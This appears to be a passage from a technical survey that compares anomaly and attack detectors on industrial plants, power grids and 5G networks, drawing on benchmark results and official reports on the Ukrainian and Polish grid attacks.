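Plain scoring can also be too harsh, because some readings labelled as attacks look normal, for instance when the attacker acts only intermittently during the labelled period. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest crediting the whole attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) instead recommends the composite F-score, which counts recall per attack and precision per reading. The detector in the example would score 0.50, since it found the only attack but two of its three alarms were false.

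Researchers can still game some of the replacement metrics by trying several detectors and reporting the best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with random detectors on six benchmarks, none of them SWaT, WADI or HAI. No replacement was easy to game with a single attempt. When Lyu kept the best of three attempts, affiliation-F1 gave random detectors nearly competitive scores on at least a quarter of the recordings. The percentage rule of Kim and colleagues was much harder to game.

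### Scores without point adjustment

Woo and colleagues report F1 scores for 11 methods, apparently without point adjustment. They took some of the results from older papers. A selection:

| Method | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| SCDT | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

PCA (principal component analysis) is a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how sensors vary together, then measures how badly a new reading fits them. An autoencoder that can keep only the average of three pump sensors does the same thing with a single pattern. GDN and FuSAGNet are neural networks that learn how sensors are related. SCDT, which Woo and colleagues developed, learns each sensor's normal range for each combination of valve and pump settings, and passes unclear cases to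 a language model.

WADI is the hardest dataset. FuSAGNet has the best score on it but flags only 48% of the readings under attack. SCDT's precision and recall on SWaT imply a false-positive rate of about 0.45%, or about 13 false alarms a day if it makes a decision every 30 seconds.

PCA's score depends heavily on who runs it, so the table may overstate how much better deep models are. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.65 for PCA on SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.81, which equals GDN's score in the table.

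Ozbek and colleagues tested PCA under easier conditions in some ways. They split SWaT's readings at random, so readings taken seconds apart could be divided between the training and test data, and they used labelled attacks to choose the alarm threshold. Still, PCA has scored both 0.23 and 0.81 on SWaT, so a detector's large lead over PCA may come from a badly prepared PCA.

Kreso and colleagues also tested a linear model of the plant, which predicts each reading and checks whether recent prediction errors still have their usual distribution. It scored slightly higher than TranAD, a larger transformer model, on both SWaT (0.832 against 0.825) and WADI (0.615 against 0.602). These results give no reason to prefer the larger model.

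### Thresholds that fail within days

It is hard to tell from an F1 score whether a threshold set during normal operation will still work later. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, using five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They combined each detector's errors into one score with a common formula and set the threshold to flag 1% of the normal training readings.

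On the later SWaT recording, the same threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings for four of the five detectors, so an operator would have had an alarm almost all the time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. SWaT's training data covers seven days and the recording with attacks covers the next four, so this shift happened much faster than the drift that usually worries network operators.

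One remedy is to keep updating the detector's estimate of which errors are normal, using recent data. Shi and colleagues tried this with the preceding 12 hours of readings, pausing the updates when alarms were unusually frequent. On WADI, the area under GDN's ROC curve rose from 0.450, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.785. On SWaT, however, GeCo's fell from 0.887 to 0.518. Updating can therefore make a good estimate worse, and it also risks learning an attack as normal.

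Shi and colleagues then updated only the detectors whose errors stayed far above the level expected from training. The average area across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset rose to 0.809, compared with 0.751 when no detectors were updated and 0.759 when all were. However, they chose which detectors to update using the whole recording, which an operator would not have in advance. On short batches from real chemical processes, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings that met the rule's criterion for an update.

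### Attacks left out of the training data

Kus and colleagues tested how well three published supervised classifiers recognise attacks that were not in their training data. They used 274,628 messages from a gas-pipeline testbed with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the messages belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories.

Kus and colleagues tested three classifiers, which were a random forest, a support vector machine and a BLSTM (an LSTM that reads a sequence in both directions). They removed one category from the training data at a time and measured recall on that category.

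Recall fell sharply for some attack types. The BLSTM's recall on forged commands that change the state of a device fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The random forest's recall on commands that change settings, such as a target pressure, fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. The paper's summary gives a range of 3.2% to 14.7% for the worst attack types, which does not include the 2.2% in its detailed results.

Detection fell much less for other categories. The random forest and the BLSTM still caught practically every forged function code, the part of a message that specifies which kind of operation a device should perform. The support vector machine caught 54%. These attacks use codes that never occur in normal operation, as do some scanning attacks that remained in the training data. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest and the BLSTM on only one of these two categories, both classifiers generally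 recognised the other.

Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of the attacks in their training data. The results for single attack types also support this. If the training data lacked one attack on the target pressure but contained a similar one, the classifiers usually still detected the missing attack. They were worse at detecting false pressure readings inside the normal range, such as 7.52, after training on absurd values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹.

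This is strong evidence against trusting a supervised classifier to detect new attacks, though it comes from one very small plant. The finding does not apply to detectors trained only on normal data. The researchers also tried to include four more published detectors, but could not get the programs from their authors or reproduce the reported results.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

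*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between simulated and real plant data. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on 143 channels of data recorded from a real test loop. The loop circulates liquid sodium, a coolant in some nuclear reactors.

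Each detector was trained only on normal data from the process Blakely tested it on. Four were classical statistical methods, including PCA. Two were neural networks: an autoencoder and an LSTM that forecasts the next readings. The other five learn which sensors depend on or influence each other.

Blakely added nine kinds of disturbance to the recorded data, based on an analysis of how someone could make the facility's control system unsafe. Each disturbance adapts to the normal range of the instruments it changes, so the same program can run on two very different plants. The simulator lacks the equipment for two of the nine.

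The main results are for the second of four severity levels. At this level, readings often move far from their usual values but stay within the limits set for each channel, so an ordinary limit alarm stays silent. Blakely fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1% before seeing any results, which means about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The figures are the share of disturbed readings flagged by the best detector of each kind:

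| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature readings shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related readings shifted consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
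| Sensors frozen at abnormal values | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the plant, the best classical method flagged every disturbed reading in seven of the nine cases, while neither neural network flagged more than 12% of them in any case. The simulator results were a fairly good guide to how the classical methods would do on the plant, except on the flow oscillation, but a poor guide to how the neural networks would do. The LSTM and the autoencoder each flagged all of the drift on the simulator but a tenth of it on the plant.

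No detector caught the replay attack on either process. Process readings lack the counters that can reveal a replay in substation messages.

Each perfect score comes from whichever classical method did best on that disturbance, so the scores do not show that any one method caught all seven. An operator who ran all four methods would get up to four times as many false alarms as with one, or about 12 a day if none coincided. The classical group also had four chances at a good score, compared with the neural group's two.

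No single method is likely to be enough, because each misses some kinds of change. Change-point detection, one of the four, scores how quickly readings are changing. When an attacker shifts a sensor by a constant amount, the differences between consecutive readings stay the same, so this method did no better than chance. It ranked frozen sensors as less suspicious than normal data, because a frozen sensor changes less than a healthy one, whose readings always carry some noise. PCA separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly because it compares levels rather than rates of change.

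The autoencoder's result on frozen sensors also shows why it helps to evaluate detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate. Its area under the ROC curve was high, at 0.965, but with three false alarms a day, neither neural network flagged more than about 10% of the disturbed readings.

### How far the plant result goes

An operator may notice an attack even when the detector flags a small share of the readings. A disturbance that lasts an hour covers 120 readings. A detector that flags 12% of them raises about 14 alarms in that hour, compared with the usual three a day, so an attentive operator would probably notice. If it flags only 1% or 2%, it raises one or two alarms, which look like ordinary false alarms. The neural networks may therefore have detected about four of the nine disturbances, and they probably missed the rest.

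Both networks were small, and Blakely never tuned their settings. The autoencoder compressed each reading into four numbers, whether the process had 53 channels or 143, while PCA kept as many patterns as it needed to explain 95% of the variation. This difference may account for part of the gap on the plant. The results are good evidence against installing a standard network without tuning it, but weaker evidence against deep learning in general.

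The test period also lies inside the training period, so each detector had already been trained on the undisturbed version of the data in which it had to find a disturbance. This removes the effect of drift, which caused so much trouble for four of Shi and colleagues' five detectors, so the results don't show how well the detectors would perform in later months. A neural network can fit its training data more closely than a simple method can, and Blakely did not measure whether this helped or hurt it.

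The disturbances are synthetic too. Blakely changed recorded values, so the control system never reacted to the changes. In a real plant, a forged valve command would cause further changes, which might make an attack easier or harder to detect. The disturbances also don't adapt to the detector, as a skilled attacker might.

The sodium loop and the chemical plant also differ in equipment, dynamics and number of sensors, so the comparison cannot show that simulation itself caused the drop.

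### Faults in pilot plants

In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about process faults, using many more methods. They tested 26 deep and four classical methods on data from two distillation set-ups in pilot plants at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

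No method was consistently best. The ranking changed with the process and with whether methods were scored by F1 or by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Three years earlier, in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), Hartung, Franks and colleagues had compared 27 deep methods on the simulation alone and recommended those that reconstruct their input. The pilot-plant results make any such general recommendation hard to support.

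Blakely's rankings were somewhat more stable. At the 0.1% budget, about 78% of detector pairs ranked in the same order on the simulator and the plant, though with only ten detectors this could partly be luck. The rankings may have been more stable because Blakely used the same disturbances on both, whereas each process in the pilot-plant study had its own faults. In Blakely's data, changing the disturbance altered the ranking more than changing the plant did.

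An engineer choosing a detector should therefore check whether the test contains the right kinds of fault, as well as whether it uses real data. Better data is becoming available. *NoBOOM*, a collection published in 2025, includes labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### Attacks hidden in the normal data

A plant's own training records may contain attacks because an intruder went unnoticed or an engineer merged the wrong files. Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage by adding attack readings to SWaT's normal training data. If attack readings made up 1% of a week of recordings, they would cover about 100 minutes.

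| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest loss in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The LSTM autoencoder had the best score with clean data, but its score fell to 0.440 when randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data were added. PCA's score fell by at most 0.045, even at 10%. This is probably because PCA keeps only the broad patterns in the data, which a few attack readings hardly change, while a large network can also learn to reproduce the attacks.

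The local outlier factor, a simple classical method, was even less robust than the neural networks. It compares a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so if one of those neighbours is an attack reading, a similar attack looks normal.

The added readings came from the same series of attacks as the test data, so the experiment resembles a case where an intruder repeats an attack that is already in the records. A new attack might damage the scores less. Ozbek and colleagues also chose thresholds with clean, labelled data, which few plants could do. They did not test an attacker who designs the contamination to mislead a particular detector. Earlier research showed that such an attacker can distort PCA too.

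### When a deep model might be worth it

The argument for deep models is that plants behave nonlinearly and don't always run in the same way. A sensor value may be normal while a tank fills and abnormal while it drains. A neural network can in principle learn such rules from data, including how readings change over time, while PCA uses one fixed set of patterns. The LSTM autoencoder's lead on clean SWaT data fits this argument, although its test was different from PCA's and in some ways stricter.

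The networks had little chance to use this ability at Blakely's plant, because it ran in a steady state in 96.4% of the labelled segments and the recordings contain no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects deep models to overtake the classical ones at plants that often start up, shut down or change products. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The evidence currently favors simple methods for a plant that runs steadily. They detected more anomalies on the sodium loop, and some tolerate dirty training data. Blakely also cites Kravchik and Shabtai, who found that a well-prepared PCA detected many of the attacks in three public industrial datasets.

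Speed matters less in an industrial plant than on a busy network link. Kreso and colleagues measured 75 milliseconds per step for TranAD on an ordinary processor and 0.12 milliseconds for their linear model. Both can easily keep up with one reading per second. The difference would matter on a small controller with little spare computing power.

A limit alarm on each sensor is simpler still, and in Blakely's tests it raised no false alarms. It caught 67% and 83% of the disturbed readings in the frozen-sensor attack at the two most severe levels, but none at the two milder ones. For most other disturbances it caught little even at the highest level. A learned detector can therefore add to what limit alarms catch, provided that it also beats a carefully prepared PCA on the plant's own data with the same number of false alarms.

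## How well do learned detectors protect power grids?

Power-grid operators already have a detector based on physics rather than training data. They take more measurements than they need and check whether the readings are consistent with each other. Researchers have proposed learned detectors mainly to find falsified readings that pass this check. Some do very well on simulated grids, but one stopped working entirely when the grid's layout changed. In the best-documented attacks on real grids, the intruders did their damage by means other than such falsified readings.

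### The check that operators already run

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The state of the grid consists of the voltage at every bus and its phase angle, which is the timing of its alternating voltage relative to the other buses. A control centre estimates this state from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the simplified linear model:

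$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown state variables and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The program chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to precise meters. Because there are more readings than unknowns, the readings can contradict each other. The residual test raises an alarm when the contradiction is too large:

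$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

In an invented example, two lines bring power into a substation and a third takes it out. The meters read 61 and 40 megawatts going in and 98 coming out. The best-fitting flows that balance are 60, 39 and 99, so each reading differs from the fit by 1. If the third meter fails and reads 86, the best fit becomes 56, 35 and 91, and each reading differs by 5. These larger differences, called residuals, show that a reading is bad, although with only one spare meter the operator can't tell which one.

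Engineers set the threshold $\tau$ from the expected meter noise, so they can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. At a rate of 1%, a program that runs once a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that falsified readings consistent with the grid's physics leave the residual unchanged. They acknowledged that an intruder would need to know the grid's configuration and control some of its meters, neither of which is easy. Their result still led many researchers to look for detectors that use more than the residual.

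### What learned detectors add

A recurrent network compares the latest readings with earlier ones, so it may detect a change that is physically possible but unusual. A graph neural network uses the grid's layout to combine each bus's readings with those of its neighbours, then repeats the step to draw on more distant buses. It can also give each bus its own score. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) argues that operators need this because they can't correct the readings without knowing which ones are false.

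The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a graph-based detector by Boyaci and colleagues outperformed earlier ones on standard simulated grids with 14, 118 and 300 buses (the smallest is known as "IEEE 14-bus"). All the tests of grid-wide state estimation described here use simulated grids of this kind, some with real electricity demand records as input. The review adds that the availability and quality of data affect progress in the whole field.

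*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) compared two simpler methods on falsified readings that gradually shift the estimated phase angle. The first forecasts the next estimate and adds up the forecast errors. The second uses PCA, the statistical method that did well on industrial plants, to learn how voltages across the grid normally vary together, then measures how far each new estimate departs from those patterns.

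Hoque and colleagues set both methods to a false-alarm target of 5%. On the 118-bus grid, the PCA method detected the shift in every trial when the angle changed by 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected the shift in 48% of trials and the forecasting method in 14%, not far above the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. Forecasting methods tend to miss slow changes like these. They conclude that what a detector observes matters more than which model it uses.

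Their tests on recorded attacks support this. They divided paired recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements into 1,529 half-second windows, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. A random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.96 when they shuffled the windows and 0.88 when they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones. A graph neural network that had no information about the grid's layout offered no clear advantage. Even the lower score may be too high, because each kind of attack has its own recording, and a classifier could learn to recognize the recording rather than the attack.

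### When the layout of the grid changes

Operators switch lines in and out of service to make repairs, relieve overloads and respond to faults. Each change alters $H$, so the same demand produces different readings. A detector trained on raw readings may then treat normal operation as an attack, or miss attacks it used to catch.

In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested the detection of falsified readings on simulated grids with 14, 39, 57 and 118 buses, using demand records from Texas and the western United States. A neural network that had learned from past measurements generated the falsified readings. They tested each grid in its original layout and in three others with lines removed or added.

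Detection was already difficult before any line changed. Five classifiers trained on an older kind of falsified reading faced the new kind on the 14-bus grid. Four of them had F1 scores of at least 0.989 on the older kind and found none of the new kind. The researchers then trained detectors on the new kind and changed the layout:

| Detector on the 14-bus grid | F1, same layout | F1, changed layout |
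|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw readings | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Neural network, size of residual only | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Fixed rule with upper and lower limits on the residual | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Standard residual test, upper limit only | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The two successful methods use the same statistic as the standard test, the sum of the squared residuals after scaling each by its expected noise. In normal operation, this sum averages $m - n$, the number of spare measurements, whichever lines are connected. On this grid the average is 41, and the standard test raises an alarm above 56.9. For the falsified readings, the sum averaged about 8, because the neural network had reproduced the regular part of the measurements without their random noise. The standard test has no lower limit, so it doesn't flag readings that fit the physics too well. The falsified readings were still harmful,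 with a median error of 4.9 megawatts on the worst-affected line, about 16% of its flow.

The fixed rule needs no training data. It flags sums below about 25 or above about 61, so it wrongly flags 5% of normal snapshots. With equal numbers of normal and falsified snapshots in the test, its F1 score implies a recall of about 99%. But if the program ran once a minute, the rule would raise 72 false alarms a day. Guidance for industrial control rooms allows 144 alarms a day in total at a console, so the rule's false alarms alone would take up half of that limit. The trained version's score implies a false-positive rate of at most 1.2%, or up to 17 false alarms a day.

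This is a strong result against one kind of attack, but falsified readings with a normal amount of noise would not stand out in this way. The researchers leave attackers who account for noise to future work. The method also did worse when errors at different meters were correlated, and the F1 score of a rule calibrated on normal data fell to about 0.64. If that rule still flagged 5% of normal snapshots, it would have found only about half of the falsified ones.

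The control centre must also know the grid's current layout. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) warns that even operators may lack an accurate model, because grids keep changing, other companies own some of the equipment and updates are infrequent. With the wrong $H$, untampered readings can produce a large residual.

Training on more layouts, up to ten, raised the F1 score of the detector that reads raw measurements to about 0.5, where it stopped improving. *Universal Graph Learning for Power System Reconfigurations* (2025) trains a graph network on 1,200 configurations of a 33-bus grid. But no training set can cover every case. Twenty lines that can each be open or closed have about a million combinations, though many would never occur in practice.

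### New generation, storms and missing recordings

Solar and wind farms can change a grid's normal behaviour without any switching. Clouds crossing several solar farms can shift power flows across a region within minutes. A detector trained before the farms were built may flag this shift as an attack. Storms are harder still, because several lines may fail in quick succession while demand and generation also change. False alarms during a storm would come when operators have the least time to check them.

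The two 2026 studies provide little evidence on such events. In Hoque and colleagues' time-varying simulations, normal variation comes from demand, which follows a slow cycle with random fluctuations. Liu, Wu and Liu compare settled states before and after a line change, not the disturbance in between. The false-alarm rate during a stormy week could be much higher than the rate measured under these conditions.

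Real recordings would also show whether meter errors are correlated. Phasor measurement units, which take precisely synchronised readings at many points in the grid, could record switching and storms in detail. Hoque and colleagues left these measurements out of their state-estimation tests, and neither study tested state estimation on a utility's own readings. As with process plants, good simulator results are not enough to predict performance on real equipment.

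### Substation and control-centre traffic

Messages between a control centre and its substations are easier to model than the state of a whole grid, because the same devices exchange the same few types of message every day, whatever the weather. A detector can learn this routine from local traffic without a model of the grid.

Hoque and colleagues tested detectors on traffic from real and virtual substations that use IEC 60870-5-104, a common protocol for remote control. Detectors that read only the message headers found 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, such as which messages appeared and how often, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages. The headers do not contain those values, so a larger neural network reading the same headers would have the same problem.

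One of their models is little more than a table of how often each type of command occurs in normal traffic. It gives a command with probability $P$ a surprise score of $-\log P$, so a command that makes up 10% of normal messages scores 2.3 and one that makes up 0.01% scores 9.2. The model also counts commands that never occurred in the normal data. An engineer can check this table by hand, which is hardly possible with a neural network.

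Fixed rules are simpler still. An operator can list which devices may communicate and which commands each may send, then raise an alarm on anything else. The replay and masquerade attacks on substation messages described earlier put message counters out of sequence, and a rule could check the sequence directly. McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero (2021), in *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems*, wrote detection rules by hand from what was known about the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. They considered some of the rules ready for production and others a proof of concept.

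A list of permitted devices and commands can't stop an intruder who takes over an operator's workstation from sending permitted commands, because the workstation is a permitted device.

### What monitoring noticed in real attacks

Official reports on attacks in Ukraine and Poland show how long defenders had to notice the intruders:

| Attack | Earliest known activity | Date of damage | Time between |
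|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, three distribution companies | May 2014 (probable) | 23 December 2015 | About 19 months |
| Ukraine, transmission substation | Early 2016 (probable) | 17 December 2016 | About 10 months |
| Poland, large heat and power plant | March to May 2025 (possibly another intruder) | 29 December 2025 | 7 to 10 months |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant | 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 11 days |

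In all four cases, the intruders sent commands, disabled equipment or destroyed data. None relied on plausible false readings to mislead state estimation, so even a perfect detector of such readings would probably not have prevented the damage.

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, reports that the companies hit in the 2015 attack believe the intruders used stolen but valid login details. The intruders opened breakers with the companies' own remote-access tools or control software. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) found no sign that anyone was continuously monitoring the control networks, though it relied on press reports for this point.

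At one company, operators noticed the attack when the cursors on their screens began to move by themselves and open breakers. At another, the intruders sent commands from an unauthorised program, which a list of permitted devices might have caught. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on this attack, there were 48 earlier signs of the intrusion, including suspicious emails and unusual network connections, and staff could readily have noticed 34 of them.

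A year later, malware built to attack power grids cut power in and around Kyiv for just over an hour. The laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* on the 2016 attack (2022) counts 353 noticeable signs in its summary and 418 in a table. Neither figure measures how easily an operator could have detected the attack, because the analysts knew what they were looking for and did not count harmless events that would have looked the same. Experts were slow to identify the malware even after the outage. The security company ESET alerted another company, Dragos, to it in June 2017, and Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) then confirmed the malware's role in the attack.

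The Polish attacks provide better evidence about defences in actual use. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by one of Poland's national incident-response teams, describes damage at at least 30 wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with grid operators but kept generating. At sites with one make of controller, recovered logs had recorded network scanning and login attempts four days before the damage.

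At the large plant, which heats nearly half a million customers, antivirus software failed to recognise the program that the intruder used to destroy data. The program was running on more than 100 machines by the time security software on the plant's computers stopped it with canary files, which trigger an alert when a program starts to change them and do not rely on a model of normal behaviour.

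A learned detector might not have worked well at this plant, because the intruder moved between computers with the same remote-desktop tool as the staff and, in the early months, worked mostly during business hours. Earlier warnings did not end the intrusions either. The security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months before the attack, but in July an intruder still copied the plant's entire database of user accounts.

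The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Its turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m., and staff initially blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance. They started repairs while the intruder was still in the network. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), investigators treated the failure as a possible attack only because they knew about the other attacks that day. By contrast, *The Mumbai 2020 Power Outage* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) reports that equipment failures caused the outage in Mumbai, and that the investigation uncovered malware the grid operators hadn't known about.

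The intruder at the smaller Polish plant left signs that simple monitoring could have caught. Through a controller that linked the plant to a private mobile network, the intruder made failed attempts to log in to the firewall, scanned the plant's network on a Sunday and connected to three other controllers on Christmas Day. CERT Polska recommends allowing such a device only the connections it needs and monitoring it for unexpected traffic. An alarm would have given staff up to 11 days to respond, but they might have explained it away too, because contractors were working in the plant.

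## What do tests on 5G radio and core networks show?

Published tests of 5G detectors, like tests of power-grid detectors, mostly use small test networks and simulators. In one of the more careful tests, measurements from the radio side revealed most attacks within ten seconds. Ten seconds may be early enough to limit a long attack, but it is far longer than the few milliseconds of delay that vendors advertise for 5G connections. Other studies report nearly perfect scores, often on a dataset where a classifier can exploit how the traffic was recorded.

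### Where a detector can sit

Many recent experiments use an open radio access network (O-RAN), in which an operator can combine base-station parts from different suppliers. The radio unit sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit does the most time-sensitive processing and measures signal quality and transmission errors. The central unit passes traffic between the distributed units and the core, so it is a good place to collect flow records.

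Two controllers adjust the radio network while it runs. The near-real-time controller works in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time controller takes longer than a second (Spinelli, Municio and colleagues, 2026, *DAST*). Anything that has to happen faster than 10 milliseconds must run in the base station.

| Place | What a detector can observe there | Time for each decision |
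|---|---|---|
| Radio and distributed units | Radio signal, signal quality, transmission errors | Under 10 ms for the most urgent actions |
| Near-real-time controller | Reports on devices and cells from several base stations | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Non-real-time controller | Longer histories from many parts of the radio network | Over 1 s |
| Core | Registrations, messages between core functions, users' traffic | Depends on the task |

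The 5G standard also includes an analytics function in the core, which gathers data from the other core functions. It can detect a pattern across a whole city, such as thousands of devices registering at once, but it is poorly placed to detect brief radio interference in one cell. The two-level design from 2018 was meant to combine local and city-wide detection, with its fast stage near the base stations and its slow stage in the core.

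The time limits cover the whole cycle of measuring, sending data, computing and acting. If a base station reports its measurements once per second, even an instantaneous model can't react within 10 milliseconds.

### Why near-perfect scores on 5G-NIDD say little

Researchers often test 5G attack detectors on the 5G-NIDD dataset, which Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022) recorded over two days on a test network in Oulu, Finland. Two Raspberry Pi computers, each connected through a different indoor base station, attacked a server with floods, slower denial-of-service attacks and port scans. Meanwhile, real phones produced normal traffic by browsing, streaming video, logging in to other machines and transferring files. The eight hours of recordings contain 1,215,890 flows.

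Almost any classifier does well on this data. In tests by Samarakoon and colleagues, a single decision tree classified 99.90% of flows correctly and a neural network 99.85%. In *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) found that XGBoost wrongly flagged 11 of 95,543 normal flows and missed 54 of 147,631 attack flows. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data, wrongly flagged 8 and missed 126. It also took 30 times as long per flow, though both models needed less than 20 microseconds.

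Some of this success may come from features unrelated to the traffic. Samarakoon and colleagues removed addresses and port numbers because these would give the attacks away, then ranked the remaining features by how well each one separates attacks from normal flows. The top two were "Seq" and "Offset", which come from Argus, the program that turned the packets into flow records. According to Debian's *RA(1)*, a manual for reading Argus records, "Seq" is Argus's own sequence number and "Offset" is the record's position in the file.

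A record's position in the file roughly shows when the flow occurred. During each half-hour recording of a denial-of-service attack, each attacker was active for only ten minutes, so a classifier could learn which parts of the file contain the attack. A random split makes this shortcut easier to exploit, as it does on other datasets.

The third-ranked feature was the limit on how many routers a packet can pass through. The same feature distinguished many of the simulated attacks in the 1999 DARPA recordings from normal traffic. Here it may help a classifier recognise the attackers' computers.

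In an earlier paper, *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) looked at why an XGBoost classifier raised its alarms. They list all three features among the most relevant. They describe "Offset" as a field in the packet header, which would make it a real property of the traffic, but the Argus manual contradicts this. Repeating the tests without the two record-keeping features, and with whole recordings held out, would show how much the scores depend on them.

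XGBoost misclassified 11 of 95,543 normal flows. Even if the scores were realistic, that error rate would cause about 10,000 false alarms a day at 1,000 normal flows per second.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also tried Mistral 7B, a small language model, on 300 of the flows. It classified 65% of them correctly and took about ten seconds per flow on an ordinary processor. When they added two labelled examples to each request, it classified every flow as an attack. Larger, newer models might be more accurate, but Mistral 7B took about 0.2 seconds per flow even on remote graphics hardware, which is far too slow for a first stage.

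### What the test data leaves out

The records in 5G-NIDD contain little specific to 5G. The Oulu network was "non-standalone", an early form of 5G that combines 5G radio with a 4G core. Base stations wrap users' packets in an extra layer, known as a tunnel, to send them to the core. Samarakoon and colleagues removed this layer before creating the flow records, so the records look much like those from any other internet connection.

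The normal traffic in the Oulu data is also narrow, consisting of browsing, streaming and file transfers. The recordings from a commercial 5G network that Sharma and colleagues used to identify applications include online games, virtual worlds and video calls. A detector trained on the Oulu traffic might treat some of these as anomalies. Other 5G papers use data unrelated to mobile networks, such as the campus botnet traffic used for the 2018 design.

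Some newer datasets cover attacks on the core network. In their 2025 paper, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used one with 7,199 flows, where the attacks use forged or excessive requests to disconnect users or discard their data. Their classifier found every attack in the test data, which they attributed to the dataset's small size. The test data included only 411 normal flows, so even zero false alarms would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.7%.

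Another dataset they used covers 21 kinds of attack on the messages that control 4G and 5G connections, but only 4% of its records are normal. *5G Core GTP-U Attack Dataset* (Wengappuli Arachchige, Hewa and Siriwardhana, 2025) provides a separate collection of attacks on the tunnel layer, which are missing from 5G-NIDD.

### Fast hardware for the core

A detector that inspects core messages before they take effect has to be fast. In *Machine Learning 5G Attack Detection in Programmable Logic*, Coldwell, Conger and colleagues (2023) tested the speed of such detectors at Idaho National Laboratory. They simulated a 5G core and recorded ten kinds of attack, including requests for a subscriber's data and the registration of a fake core function. They trained two kinds of autoencoder on normal messages only, then ran them on a graphics processor and on two boards with FPGAs, the configurable chips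 that FENIX uses alongside a network switch.

| Model | Hardware | Latency | Packets per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | FPGA (ZCU104) | 0.24 ms | 9,740 | 92.6% |
| Autoencoder | FPGA (VCK190) | 0.28 ms | 33,000 | 91.6% |
| Autoencoder | Graphics processor | 1.15 ms | 33,600 | 92.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | FPGA (ZCU104) | 0.31 ms | 6,630 | 84.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | FPGA (VCK190) | 0.35 ms | 23,600 | 83.5% |
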